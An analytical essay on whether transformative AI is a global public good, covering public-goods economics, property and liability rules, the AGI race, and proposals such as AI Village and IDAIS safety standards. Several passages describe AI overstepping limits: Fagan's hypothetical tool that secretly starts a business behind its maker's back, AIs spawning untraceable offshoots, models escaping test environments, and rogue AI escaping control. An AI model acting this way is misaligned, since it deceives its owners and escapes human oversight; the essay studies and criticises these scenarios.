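# Transformative AI as a global public good: whether property and market rules are enough, and what would replace them

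## Kinds of goods, and which kind AI is

A global public good benefits people in nearly every country. One person can enjoy it without leaving less for anyone else, and no one can prevent others from enjoying it. A stable climate is the usual example, and the eradication of a disease is another. In 2024 several groups of scientists and a United Nations advisory body applied the idea to artificial intelligence, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The systems at issue are mostly transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough that its full deployment would profoundly change the economy, the labour market and national security.

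How AI is classified matters because different kinds of goods have different rules. Most countries leave ordinary goods to property rights, contracts and prices, and pay for public goods through taxes. Crowcroft and Nakib argue in an essay that rules made for ordinary, interchangeable goods cannot govern transformative AI, and that it needs lasting institutions built around the interests of all humanity. Others would keep property and market rules but adjust them. These positions are hard to compare when "AI" can mean a chip, a file, a subscription or a danger.

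### Rival, excludable and fungible

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally cannot eat it, but if he listens to a Bruckner symphony, there is no less of it for her. A good is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. A landowner can turn trespassers away, but someone who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from using its light. The economist Paul Samuelson built a theory on the first property in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added the second in 1959. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Goods* uses these same examples and combines the two properties to get four kinds of goods.

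| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private goods: food, clothes, cars | Common-pool resources: ocean fish, groundwater |
| **Not rival** | Club goods: cinemas, streaming services | Public goods: national defence, street lighting, a stable climate |

In a 1955 paper that Knowledge Ecology International quotes in *Social Goods*, Samuelson distinguished private goods, where everyone's consumption adds up to the total, from public goods, where each person's consumption equals the total. People therefore can't choose their own quantity of a public good. A pacifist and a hawk in the same country, for example, have the same army. Likewise, people who differ over how much AI risk they would accept all live with whatever level the world ends up with.

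Goods can move between categories. Radio was a public good until digital technology let broadcasters exclude listeners who had not paid. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves. A cinema is a club good until it fills up, when each extra viewer takes a seat from someone else.

Fungibility is a separate matter. A good is fungible if any unit of it can replace any other unit, as with money or grain of a given grade. People easily run this together with being rival, or with being a physical thing, but the three properties come apart:

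- A bank deposit has no physical form to speak of, yet it is fungible, and it is rival, because two people cannot spend the same pound.
- An original painting is physical and rival, and no other painting will do in its place.
- A downloaded song is not physical. Any copy is as good as any other, and making a copy takes nothing from the person who already has one, so it is fungible without being rival.
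- A lighthouse is many tons of stone whose light no ship uses up. A lighthouse on another coast is no substitute for it.

Ordinary selling fails for goods in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, because nobody can withhold them from people who do not pay. The fact that software is immaterial does not show that markets cannot handle it, since they handle bank deposits and song licences every day. Goods do not have to be fungible either. Property law works well for houses, though no two are quite alike.

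Lawyers sometimes use "fungible" in a second sense that depends on who owns the thing. In *Market-Inalienability*, the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin (1987) calls property fungible when money could replace it without harm to its holder, and personal when it has become part of the holder's life. In an earlier article, Radin gave the example of a wedding ring, which is fungible to the jeweller but personal to the wearer.

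### Why shared benefits go unpaid for

Suppose a safety measure costs 100 to build and is worth 30 to each of ten countries. The total benefit is 300, but a country that pays for it alone loses 70. If all ten split the cost, each pays 10 and comes out 20 ahead. But a country that drops out while the others still pay gains the full 30. Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from a good without helping to pay for it. Every government can work this out, so each waits for the others and nobody builds the measure. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all contributed than if none did.

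Four of the ten countries could partly solve the problem by signing an agreement that takes effect only if all four join. Each would pay 25 for a net gain of 5, and none could leave without losing the measure. But the six countries outside would each gain 30 without paying. Every country would therefore rather be one of the six, and bargaining over who has to sign can prevent an agreement.

A large member can also solve the problem. If one of the ten is a large country that would gain 120 from the measure, it will pay the 100 by itself and come out 20 ahead, while the other nine gain 30 each. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might play this role in AI safety, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests.

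Even then the large country will usually buy too little. Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should have: it should keep adding units until the sum of everyone's marginal benefit (what one more unit is worth to each person) equals the marginal cost of that unit. In symbols,

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC.

An actor that considers only its own interest stops much earlier, where its own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost (MBᵢ = MC). To illustrate how large the gap can be, we can assume that the ten countries buy several units of safety at 100 each, and that each unit is worth less than the one before.

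| Unit | Worth to the large country | Worth to each of the nine others | Worth to all ten | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 30 | 390 | 100 |
| Second | 90 | 25 | 315 | 100 |
| Third | 60 | 20 | 240 | 100 |
| Fourth | 30 | 15 | 165 | 100 |
| Fifth | 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The ten countries together should buy four units, but the large country buys only one. So when a powerful state or a rich company voluntarily pays for safety work, that is not evidence that the world has enough of it.

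Within a country, the standard remedy is taxation. Ideally the government would tax each citizen according to how much the good is worth to them, but it has to guess this value because it cannot observe it, and people who expect to be taxed on it have a reason to understate it. Economists have designed bidding schemes that give people a reason to report the value truthfully, but these require very large side payments. The problem is harder among countries because no authority can tax them all.

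People often contribute to public goods even when they would gain more by giving nothing. In a typical experiment, ten students receive €10 each and put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If all give everything, each leaves with €20, but a student who gives nothing while the other nine give everything leaves with €28. Strictly self-interested players would give nothing, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contributions typically come to between 40 and 60 per cent of the best possible total. They fall as the game goes on, though not to zero, and rise when players can talk face to face. These results are mildly encouraging for small groups of states that meet often, but they are weak evidence about rival powers with hundreds of billions at stake. The voluntary arrangements that sustain local public goods, such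 as neighbourly norms against litter, also tend to work less well globally.

### Three ways in which efforts add up

The example so far assumed that one payment buys the whole measure. Often, though, the result depends on what several parties do and how their efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates this with the defence of a city. If the strength of the wall depends on all the builders' work together, total effort counts. If the enemy will come over at the lowest point, only the weakest link counts. If the city has several walls, one behind another, and only the highest matters, the best single effort counts.

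If three countries put in 9, 8 and 2 units of effort, the world gets 19 units of protection under total effort, 2 under weakest link, and 9 under best single effort. Under total effort, an extra unit helps whichever country adds it. Under weakest link, it helps only if the third country adds it, and the first country has wasted 7 of its 9 units. Under best single effort, the work of the second and third countries adds nothing.

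The temptation to free ride also differs. In Varian's model of total effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others do none. The same is true in the best-effort case. Under weakest link, nobody can rely on a neighbour's work, because doing less reduces one's own protection too, but nobody has a reason to do more than the others. The parties may all settle at a low level or a high one, up to the most that the least willing of them would do. They lack an agreed level, which a legal standard of care can supply.

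Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compared the three rules and concluded that voluntary supply falls short least under weakest link and most under best effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed the pattern in the laboratory. However, the shortfall is measured against the best attainable level, which is itself expensive to raise when everyone must do the work. Varian also shows that when costs differ, adding parties makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because each newcomer may be the one who finds care most costly. In this respect, the world is worse off if fifty countries can build dangerous AI than if three can.

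AI safety involves all three rules. Blomquist and colleagues place shared assessment standards under total effort, basic safeguards in every jurisdiction under weakest link, and a breakthrough in verifying software under best single effort.

### Consent, damages and bans on sale

Economics explains when people will pay for a good, while law determines what they may do with it. The usual starting point for the legal question is Calabresi and Melamed's article *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). A legal system must first decide who is entitled to what, such as whether a factory may pollute or its neighbours may breathe clean air. It must then choose how to protect that entitlement, and Calabresi and Melamed distinguish three ways to do this.

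Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts, so the state does not have to value it. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy the entitlement if they pay a sum that a court or another public body sets. Most accident law works this way. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell the entitlement at all, or may sell it only under certain conditions. One house can fall under all three rules. A buyer needs the owner's agreement, the government may take the house for a road and pay compensation, and a court will not enforce a sale that the owner made while drunk.

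Requiring everyone's consent can block a worthwhile deal, as Calabresi and Melamed show with the example of Guidacres, a tract of land whose 1,000 owners have a parcel each. The owners value their parcels at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town would pay $100 each to have a park there, or $10 million in all, so the park is worth making. But an owner who suspects that the town would pay more has reason to hold out for more than $10,000, and if enough owners do so, the total price passes $10 million and the park is lost. Even if the owners agree on $8 million, some citizens will claim that the park means nothing to them and hope that others make up the sum, which can also stop the deal. A liability rule avoids both problems by letting the town take the land at an official price and tax the citizens for it. However, official prices are crude, because it is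 hard to tell whether an owner who says that a parcel is worth $12,000 is bluffing or really values it that much.

The case against relying on consent is even clearer for accidents. A driver cannot negotiate in advance with everyone the car might injure. The developer of a dangerous AI system has the same problem with all of humanity, so consent in the strict sense is impossible and discussion turns to damages.

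Damages can bring about the right amount of care. In Varian's total-effort model, they do so when whoever can reduce the risk at the lowest cost must pay a penalty equal to the others' losses. Where safety depends on the weakest link, strict liability is not enough in general, and the law needs a standard of due care, with damages owed only by those who fall below it. Both rules require that someone can estimate the loss and that the defendant can pay it. Those are reasonable assumptions for a faulty product, but not for a catastrophe that killed millions. A developer whose assets cover only a small fraction of the possible harm has too little incentive to prevent it.

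Calabresi and Melamed give several grounds for banning a sale. One is that the sale may harm too many outsiders for them to organise and pay to stop it, as when a landowner sells to a polluter and the neighbours suffer. If avoiding the pollution clearly costs less than bearing it, banning the sale is simpler than pricing it. Another ground is that some harms cannot be given an agreed price, as when people object to slavery or to the sale of kidneys. They also warn that every such ban makes some group richer, so people may give high-minded reasons for a ban they want for selfish reasons. The warning applies to AI, where a rule against releasing powerful models would also protect the firms that sell access to them.

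Radin approaches bans differently. Some things, such as human organs, may be given away but not sold, and Radin is concerned with what happens when people think of such things in market terms. Treating bodily integrity as fungible implies that a person could lose it, be paid for it and be no worse off. Because the argument concerns what is integral to a person, it does not apply to a data centre. It does bear on one question in the AI debate, which is whether any payment could make up for people's loss of control over their own future.

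All three kinds of rule depend on a state to enforce them. Without one, as Calabresi and Melamed remark, "might makes right", for communal property as much as for private. Declaring that something belongs to all humanity therefore does not remove the need for someone to stop a powerful country from taking it.

### Sorting AI by layer

We can use these distinctions to say what kind of good AI is if we consider each of its layers separately.

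| Layer | Rival? | Excludable? | Fungible? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes, within a grade | Private |
| Paid model output | Yes, when servers are busy | Yes | Largely, within one model | Private, or club when capacity is spare |
| Closed weights | No | Yes, while secret | Copies are; different models are not | Club |
| Open weights | No | No | Copies are; different models are not | Public |
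| Training data | No | Varies | Mostly not | Club or public |
| Safety knowledge | No | Hardly, after publication | No | Mostly public |
| Freedom from catastrophe | No | No | No | Global public |

Chips and electricity, together called compute, are ordinary private goods. A processor that is training one firm's model cannot train another's at the same time, its owner can keep others from using it, and units of the same type are interchangeable. Paid AI output is nearly as ordinary, since each answer uses processor time and a customer whose subscription lapses loses access. Ordinary contract and property law can handle both compute and paid output, though a few suppliers may dominate these markets and governments may restrict who can buy.

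Model weights, the numbers set by training that make up an AI model, are different because a second copy takes nothing from the first. Economists make a similar point about the steam engine, an idea that everyone can use at once even though each engine serves only its user. A developer who keeps the weights on guarded servers and sells access has a club good. If the developer or a thief publishes them, they become a public good, and no one can recall the copies. Although use of the weights is not rival, the advantage of being the only one to have them is. A company or an army loses that advantage when a competitor obtains a copy, which gives owners a motive for secrecy unrelated to the cost of copying.

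Open weights are public goods in the textbook sense, but many people still get little from them. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, point out that anyone may hold a licence to a model, but running and adapting it takes computing power, data and skilled staff, which are concentrated in a few places. The people they consulted in countries less prepared for AI put more weight on free access, local languages and training. In the table's terms, a public good is of limited use to someone who cannot afford the private goods that go with it. Certifying a model as a "digital public good" under a UN-backed alliance's standard would therefore not by itself enable a rural clinic to use it.

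Training data includes more than one kind of good. It is hard to stop people from using text on the open web, and one person's reading leaves no less for others, whereas a hospital's records are excludable and should be. Stinckwich and colleagues note that the origin and licensing of training data are often opaque or subject to legal limits, so it may be unclear who has the right to exclude whom. Data is also the most visibly non-fungible layer of AI, since a million pages of English computer code cannot replace a thousand hours of spoken Wolof.

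Safety knowledge is mostly a public good, although the researchers, funding and compute needed to produce it are rival and excludable. A company can keep a new testing method to itself for a time, but Blomquist and colleagues expect such findings to spread eventually, because the field has long published its papers and code openly. Some safety knowledge also makes AI systems more capable, which gives governments a reason to withhold it.

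The bottom layer of the table is freedom from catastrophe. If no AI system causes a global disaster, everyone benefits, including people who never used AI and states that paid nothing towards preventing one. Nobody can buy a private portion of this benefit, and no AI company sells it as a product. Most of the argument for calling AI a global public good depends on this layer.

Property and market rules have difficulty with AI because one transaction can involve several kinds of goods at once. When a company sells access to a powerful model, buyer and seller exchange a private good on terms that suit them both. They may also add slightly to a risk that falls on eight billion people who had no part in the deal. Economists call such side effects externalities, and the price can leave them out even when the sale is fair to both buyer and seller.

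However, the mixture of layers suggests a way to raise money. Eighteenth-century lighthouse keepers could not charge a passing ship for the light, but ships have to dock, and a berth in port is a private good. British ports therefore collected light dues from shipowners, by the ton and the voyage, to pay for lighthouses. A levy on chips or on paid model output could fund safety research in the same way. A single government can impose such a levy on the firms within its jurisdiction, but each government would prefer that it fell on another country's firms, so the ten countries in the earlier example would face the same problem again.

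## The argument that rules for fungible goods will not do

A levy on chips would raise money but leave the ownership of AI unchanged. Crowcroft and Nakib want a larger change. In their short, playful essay *Towards International Governance of AI?*, they write that there is no time for "variants of rules that apply to fungible material goods". They ask for something long-lasting that serves pan-human interests, meaning those all people share, whatever their country. The essay is undated, but it refers to a Royal Society workshop of February 2024 as recent.

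### From intelligence to a new kind of rule

Crowcroft and Nakib say that AI governance is supposed to govern intelligence itself, meaning the ability to reason, make mistakes and invent. They suspect that the real contest is over who will own "the new means of production", after land, labour and capital.

They then list six areas in which countries already cooperate worldwide: nuclear weapons, radio spectrum, Earth orbits, sea and air traffic, recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) and weather modification. They conclude that none of these involves governing intelligence, although nuclear weapons could destroy it and recombinant DNA could both create and destroy it. None involves a technology that everyone might one day use in daily life, either.

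This step is weaker than it looks, because a precedent can be useful without sharing AI's subject matter if it deals with a similar problem, as several of the six do.

| Precedent | Problem that the rules address | Closest problem in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A few states can endanger everyone | A few developers can endanger everyone |
| Radio spectrum | Users of one frequency drown each other out | No close match, since models do not interfere with each other |
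| Orbits | Too many satellites crowd a limited space | Competition for chips and electricity, though markets already ration these |
| Sea and air traffic | Craft from many countries meet and may collide | AI agents from many countries deal with each other |
| Recombinant DNA | An experiment may escape from the laboratory | An experimental model may escape from its test environment |
| Weather intervention | One country changes conditions for others without their consent | One developer imposes a risk on others without their consent |

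The *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, 2024) took this more hopeful view, and surveyed the UN's existing institutions and legal frameworks for governance models that could apply to AI. But Crowcroft and Nakib could have put more emphasis on how much harder AI models are to detect. Inspectors can count missiles and regulators can locate a transmitter, whereas a copied model can sit unnoticed on any server large enough to hold it.

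Crowcroft and Nakib next dismiss the usual response to a new technology: more conferences, common standards, risk measurement and a scientific panel like the one for climate change. Their example is the workshop that the Royal Society held with the UN's advisory body on AI, summarised in the Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance* (2024). The UN has since created two AI bodies, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Global governance of AI* describes their mandate as mainly consultative, with no power to bind governments or companies. This partly supports the criticism of panels, but it does not show whether a more radical institution would have any more power.

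The argument about data comes later, in the essay's first proposal. Companies train models on text the public wrote, and Crowcroft and Nakib compare these companies to landlords who fenced off common pasture and then rented it back to the farmers who had grazed their cattle there for free.

### A country for AIs, or one AI for each person

Crowcroft and Nakib offer three ideas and suggest that some combination might work. One, AI Distribution for All, is a tax on the capital value of AI. The other two would change how people live with AI.

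AI Village would be a virtual country in cyberspace where AIs govern themselves. They could write a constitution or decide to do without one. They would need visas to enter the parts of cyberspace that people use. Some visas would be for jobs, and some visitors would need a sponsor. AIs could also visit the physical world on their own passports. Crowcroft and Nakib describe the result as an ecosystem into which people introduce a new species under regulation.

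Every part of cyberspace runs on chips and electricity that some company or state owns and can switch off, so the Village would be independent only for as long as a human government protected it. It would also put AI systems beyond human oversight before anyone had shown that they were safe. Border controls would be hard to run as well, because a visa officer could not tell whose agent had arrived. Fagan (2026) points out in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that if AIs had legal personality, an AI could create untraceable offshoots that work, collect payments and secretly pass the money back.

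*AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues for a more modest version, in which AIs could make contracts, hold property and sue, as companies can, but would live under human law and have no country of their own. Its formal models suggest that under today's law, humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. The new rights are meant to let both sides gain from many small transactions.

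AI Home would give each person an assistant or coach that knows everything about them and works only for them. Each person would be fully responsible for their AI and would set its rules and values once they came of age. Crowcroft and Nakib call this a kind of federated governance, because families and cultures could each choose differently.

The comparison of the AI in AI Home to a pet fits the law rather well, because the keeper of an animal owns it and often has to pay for the damage it does. AI Home is therefore close to a variant of the rules for ordinary property. It also assigns responsibility to the wrong party. The developer trains the model, and the customer can neither inspect nor repair its weights, so the developer can usually reduce the risk more cheaply. Most individuals could also pay much less compensation than a company could after a serious accident.

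Neither AI Village nor AI Home has a body to settle disputes, a budget or any means of restraining a powerful country that ignores the arrangement, and nobody has tried either one. Crowcroft and Nakib present them as ways to start thinking differently. They are reasonable for that purpose, but they are not yet the lasting institutions called for in the essay.

### Copies that use nothing up

The essay bases its proposals on four claims that it does not clearly distinguish: copying AI does not deplete it, damages cannot repair some harms, nobody should own intelligence, and developers built AI from data that belongs to everyone. A reader can accept any one of these and reject the rest, and each challenges a different part of ordinary law.

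Crowcroft and Nakib probably have this point about copying in mind when they write "fungible material goods". Taken literally, the phrase draws the wrong distinction, since copies of a model are fungible too, but not rival. The ordinary rule of competitive pricing fails here. Competition pushes a price towards the cost of producing one more unit, which is close to zero for a copied file. A developer who had to sell at that price would never recover the cost of training.

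The law has long dealt with this problem through copyrights and patents, which let creators exclude others for a limited time before the work becomes free to all. If the claim about copying is right, it supports shorter terms of protection, or governments paying for models and then releasing them, but it does not call for a global institution. Copying is also a safety reason against releasing models freely, because nobody can recall the copies of a dangerous one.

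Crowcroft's later work, however, focuses on the scarce resources needed to run a model. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) imagine that 1.47 billion smartphone users have AI built into their apps and that each phone sends 60 requests a second at peak times, or about 5.3 trillion requests a minute in total. Sixty a second is a lot for one phone, so the total is best read as an illustration. Still, they expect energy and network capacity to run short, and companies to ration access through pricing tiers, subscriptions and regional limits. Markets routinely ration scarce goods this way. The objection here is that poorer people would go without something they need for work and education, but that objection would apply equally to a fungible material good such as grain.

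### Harms that money cannot repair

Crowcroft and Nakib write that humanity gets "one shot" at certain choices, including how to govern intelligence. If they are right, the liability rule fails, because no later payment could make up for a wrong choice.

The law already makes exceptions to this rule. In most countries, a company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed the evidence that it is safe and effective. A nuclear operator needs a licence before it builds a reactor. Under the main liability treaties, it must also pay for an accident even if nobody proves it was at fault, though usually only up to a fixed limit. Because damages may not cover all the harm, governments control these activities in advance. Extending that approach to AI would mean requiring developers to get permission before they train or release certain systems. Countries would have a strong reason to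 cooperate, since a licence in one country does not bind a laboratory in another.

Agafonow and Pérez (2026, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*) connect this danger to the tragedy of the commons. In the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 version, each herder gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage to a shared pasture, so together the herders ruin it. Agafonow and Pérez see the same pattern in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most intellectual work. They call the herders' tragedy subtractive because it takes grass out of the pasture, and the AGI race additive because developers, like polluters, put something harmful into a world that everyone shares.

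Suppose that each of ten companies can gain 40 by skipping safety tests, and that each time one does so, the added risk causes every company an average loss of 10. Skipping the tests leaves that company 30 better off but the ten as a group 60 worse off. If all ten skip them, each gains 40 and loses 100, a net loss of 60. People outside the industry also bear the risk, and they gain nothing from the skipped tests.

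In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed and the risk of disaster on reaching AGI rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they should expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off, whereas below it they can expect to gain. This result is theoretical and depends on firms seeing themselves as racing. Dean Ball, OpenAI's Head of Strategic Futures, told Agenda Pública (2026) in a personal capacity that the race is a bad metaphor, but Ball also thinks governments should have ways to slow AI development if necessary.

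Lawyers often describe property as a bundle of separate rights, such as the right to use a thing, to profit from it, to sell it and to make decisions about it. A company might try to restrain itself by dividing these rights among different parties. At OpenAI, a nonprofit board held the power to decide, while investors held claims on the profits. Agafonow and Pérez ask whether this is a sound template for governing AGI and compare it with an ordinary nonprofit corporation, which some AI experts consider more trustworthy. They find that OpenAI's structure failed to keep financial backers out of its decisions. The best-known episode came in 2023, when the board used its formal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but others controlled the money and labour that the company needed. As the *Harvard Law Review* recounts in *Artificial Intelligence*, pressure from Microsoft and from staff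 whom OpenAI could not replace got Altman reinstated.

OpenAI has since become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured in return. The most important, in the group's view, requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. That mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The requirement is a real legal constraint, but it depends on officials in two American states to enforce a promise made to the whole world. Even a perfect structure at one company would not end an additive tragedy, because its rivals could go on adding risk.

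Agafonow and Pérez therefore look for a remedy outside the company. They would limit specialised chips to authorised laboratories, with access controlled as tightly as access to uranium, and require developers to isolate AGI systems in secure test environments. They fault the European Union's AI Act for regulating applications but not the underlying technology. Their remedy treats the chip, a fungible, excludable, material good, as the most practical point of control, which is far from common ownership.

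### Who may own an intelligence

Crowcroft and Nakib hope for a form of intelligence "that nobody owns and controls". Ordinarily, anything that is not a person can be someone's property, but here too the law has limits. Nobody may own a human being or patent a law of nature. American courts have also held that only a natural person can be an inventor, so an AI system cannot hold a patent on what it discovers.

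The implications depend on why owning intelligence would be wrong. If AI systems are moral creatures, as AI Village supposes, neither a company nor a family should own one, which also rules out AI Home. If the worry is that a few firms would control the economy, the moral status of AI is irrelevant, and governments could turn to competition law, public ownership or taxation. These measures limit or transfer ownership without abolishing it.

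Fagan gives a good reason not to abolish ownership, since somebody has to pay the taxes and answer for the damage. In Fagan's main example, a company called Parent builds a tool, Orphan AI, to find gaps between existing patents, and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the tool sets up a business and sells medical software based on inventions it has kept secret. Today's company law would probably forbid a business with no people behind it. If the law changed, Fagan would still award the business to Parent under accession, the doctrine that gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. Parent could also be strictly liable for harm it did not foresee.

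When nobody can trace an AI to its maker, Fagan applies first possession, the rule for wild animals. An AI on a firm's closed servers would go to that firm, while one moving through the cloud would go to whoever first gained decrypted access to it. If an AI was malicious or not worth the cost of capturing, a government or charity could offer a bounty. Fagan sees no advantage in making such systems state property by default, since the state would not control them until it captured them, and the declaration would discourage others from trying.

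Property law has adapted in this way before. Internet addresses at first went to whoever registered them. After speculators bought up famous names to resell, American courts, and then Congress in 1999, gave trademark owners a better claim to those names.

This is a strong answer to the claim that AI is too strange for property law, but a weaker one to the danger of catastrophe. Fagan is mainly concerned with AI that does useful work and escapes tax. A bounty attracts hunters only after a system has got loose, and naming an owner does not ensure that the owner has enough money to compensate people worldwide. Property law can adapt to establish who owns an AI system without settling whether anyone should have been allowed to build it.

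### The fenced pasture

In the enclosure analogy, the pasture is the text and images that people have put online. Crowcroft and Nakib liken this material to oxygen and mention Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers have used for training. Developers took the material without bargaining with the people who made it, which strains the ordinary rule of payment by agreement.

But much of this material was never common property. Anyone can read a newspaper's website, but the publisher still holds the copyright. Copyright law does have exceptions. A 2019 European Union directive, for example, lets companies mine text they can lawfully access unless the rights holder objects. Existing law thus gives large publishers some bargaining power, but it gives little to someone who answered strangers' questions on a forum for years and none to the heirs of whoever first sang a folk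 tune.

One of the accession doctrines that Fagan lists seems to fit this dispute. When two people's materials are combined into a single product, it belongs to whoever supplied the more valuable part. Crowcroft and Nakib say that the real value of AI lies in its data. If so, the public would own the models under this rule. A developer would reply that web pages do nothing until someone adds chips and engineering. Both inputs are necessary, so there is no clear way to rank them. The rule also awards everything to one side, and it works poorly when that side consists of billions of people who each contributed a tiny amount. Ordinary property law can't settle this dispute, and any division between developers and the public has to be a political decision.

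The analogy is also imperfect, because villagers who lost their pasture could no longer graze their animals, whereas a web page is still there after a developer copies it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that copying does not diminish a dataset but notes that hosting, documenting and maintaining it take labour and money. The damage may therefore come slowly, as people lose the will to contribute. Anna Tumadóttir, quoted in *The Tragedy of AI (and what to do about it)*, fears that users of shared resources move from feeling that "this is for all of us" to feeling entitled to them, and that people then stop giving back. Crowcroft and Nakib similarly fear that what sustains these resources will run out.

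Garrido-Merchán also draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who distinguished open access from a true commons, which Hardin had confused. Under open access, anyone can take as much as they like. In a true commons, a known community sets rules for its members, monitors the resource and punishes violations, mildly at first. Ostrom documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had run this way, some of them for centuries. The public web is much closer to open access, so anyone who wanted to govern it as a commons would first have to decide who its members are. That is feasible for a data cooperative or an Indigenous community's records but very hard for everything ever posted online. Stronger copyright would not restore a commons either. The legal scholar James Boyle, whom Garrido-Merchán cites, describes the growth of intellectual property as a "second enclosure"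 of what had been free to all.

Crowcroft and colleagues instead conclude from the public origin of the data that access to AI should become a civil right. They reason that patents and copyrights expire because knowledge ultimately belongs to the public, and that libraries then make it available to readers whatever their income. They also observe that the EU's AI Act puts duties on providers without guaranteeing anyone affordable access. The library comparison supports free access to old knowledge more clearly than free use of a new and costly service. People also learn from public libraries and then charge for their skills, and few would say that they owe the public free work in return. The case that an AI company owes the public something is stronger, because it draws on nearly everyone's writing at once and may then compete with the writers.

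### Whether AI needs rules of its own

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects the essay's starting point. Mueller (2024) argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* that what people call AI is a worldwide digital ecosystem of computers, networks, data and software, rather than a new technology with distinctive governance problems. On this view, "governing intelligence" is a confused idea, and lawmakers should deal with specific uses of specific systems.

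Mueller takes the argument further in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a *Journal of Cyber Policy* article whose subtitle calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) introduced an earlier version. It identifies two mistakes behind the fear of AGI: attributing human-like goals and a drive for self-preservation to machines, and assuming that superior calculation would bring unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. It argues that the myth leads governments to neglect immediate harms and centralise control over the digital economy.

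Doubts about whether AI can become general have become harder to defend, because by late 2026 single models were doing expert work in mathematics, programming and science. Experts still disagree about what to call this. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, disputes a *Nature* commentary declaring that AGI had already arrived, and objects to inferring a mind from behaviour. That dispute matters a great deal for AI Village, which makes little sense if AIs have no inner life, but much less for safety, since a system that helps someone build a weapon is dangerous whether or not it thinks.

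Mueller's doubts about AI's power are more convincing. An AI that excels at mathematics does not automatically control a factory or an army. People decide what to connect it to, though they are connecting it to more and more. Fagan describes agents that could collect payments, pay for their own servers and invest in new capabilities. Such agents would be far from omnipotent, but they could do damage that nobody told them to do.

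The warning about centralisation also applies whether or not AGI is an illusion. If governments guarded chips as they guard uranium and supplied only authorised laboratories, the companies that already lead would probably be the first to qualify. A rule meant to protect everyone could then concentrate control of the most powerful AI more than the market would have.

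## AI safety as a global public good, and the company pauses of 2026

Many AI scientists make the narrower claim that only the safety of AI is a global public good, and that chips, models and profits can stay in private hands. Someone who thinks property law suits AI well could agree, just as supporters of free markets accept tax-funded armies. The claim leaves open what counts as safety, who should pay for it, and whether companies will supply enough of it voluntarily. Two leading companies interrupted their training of new models in 2026, which gave some evidence on the last question.

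### From AI to AI safety

The best-known version of the claim dates from September 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met in Venice. IDAIS brings together leading AI scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton. It is modeled on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Gardels reprints the group's recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists warned that malicious use of AI, or a loss of human control over it, could be catastrophic for everyone. They concluded that because the risks are global, the world should "recognize AI safety as a global public good".

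They wanted an international body to make sure every country adopts minimum safety measures, such as a register of models. Developers would have to show their own governments that a system will not cross agreed red lines, such as replicating autonomously or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. For the most capable systems, developers would submit a safety case, a reasoned demonstration that the design makes harm improbable. Governments, companies and philanthropists would also pay into funds for independent research on safety and on ways for countries to verify each other's claims. These funds were meant to grow to a third of AI research and development spending, but nothing close to that scale exists.

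The scientists also suggested that countries could deal with free riders by making access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. This would let governments withhold trade from countries that contribute nothing to safety but cannot be excluded from its benefits.

Gardels describes the same consensus as one about "regulating AI as a global public good", without the word "safety", and people often use the two phrases interchangeably. The technology itself fits the definition badly. Blomquist and colleagues note that some writers call AI a global public good because it could help with climate change or public health. They add that American limits on technology transfer in January 2025 showed how easily a government can exclude others from it.

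In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) also treats AI itself as a global public good. He argues that societies can flourish alongside transformative AI only if they manage it as one, because it creates three new kinds of catastrophic risk: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs.

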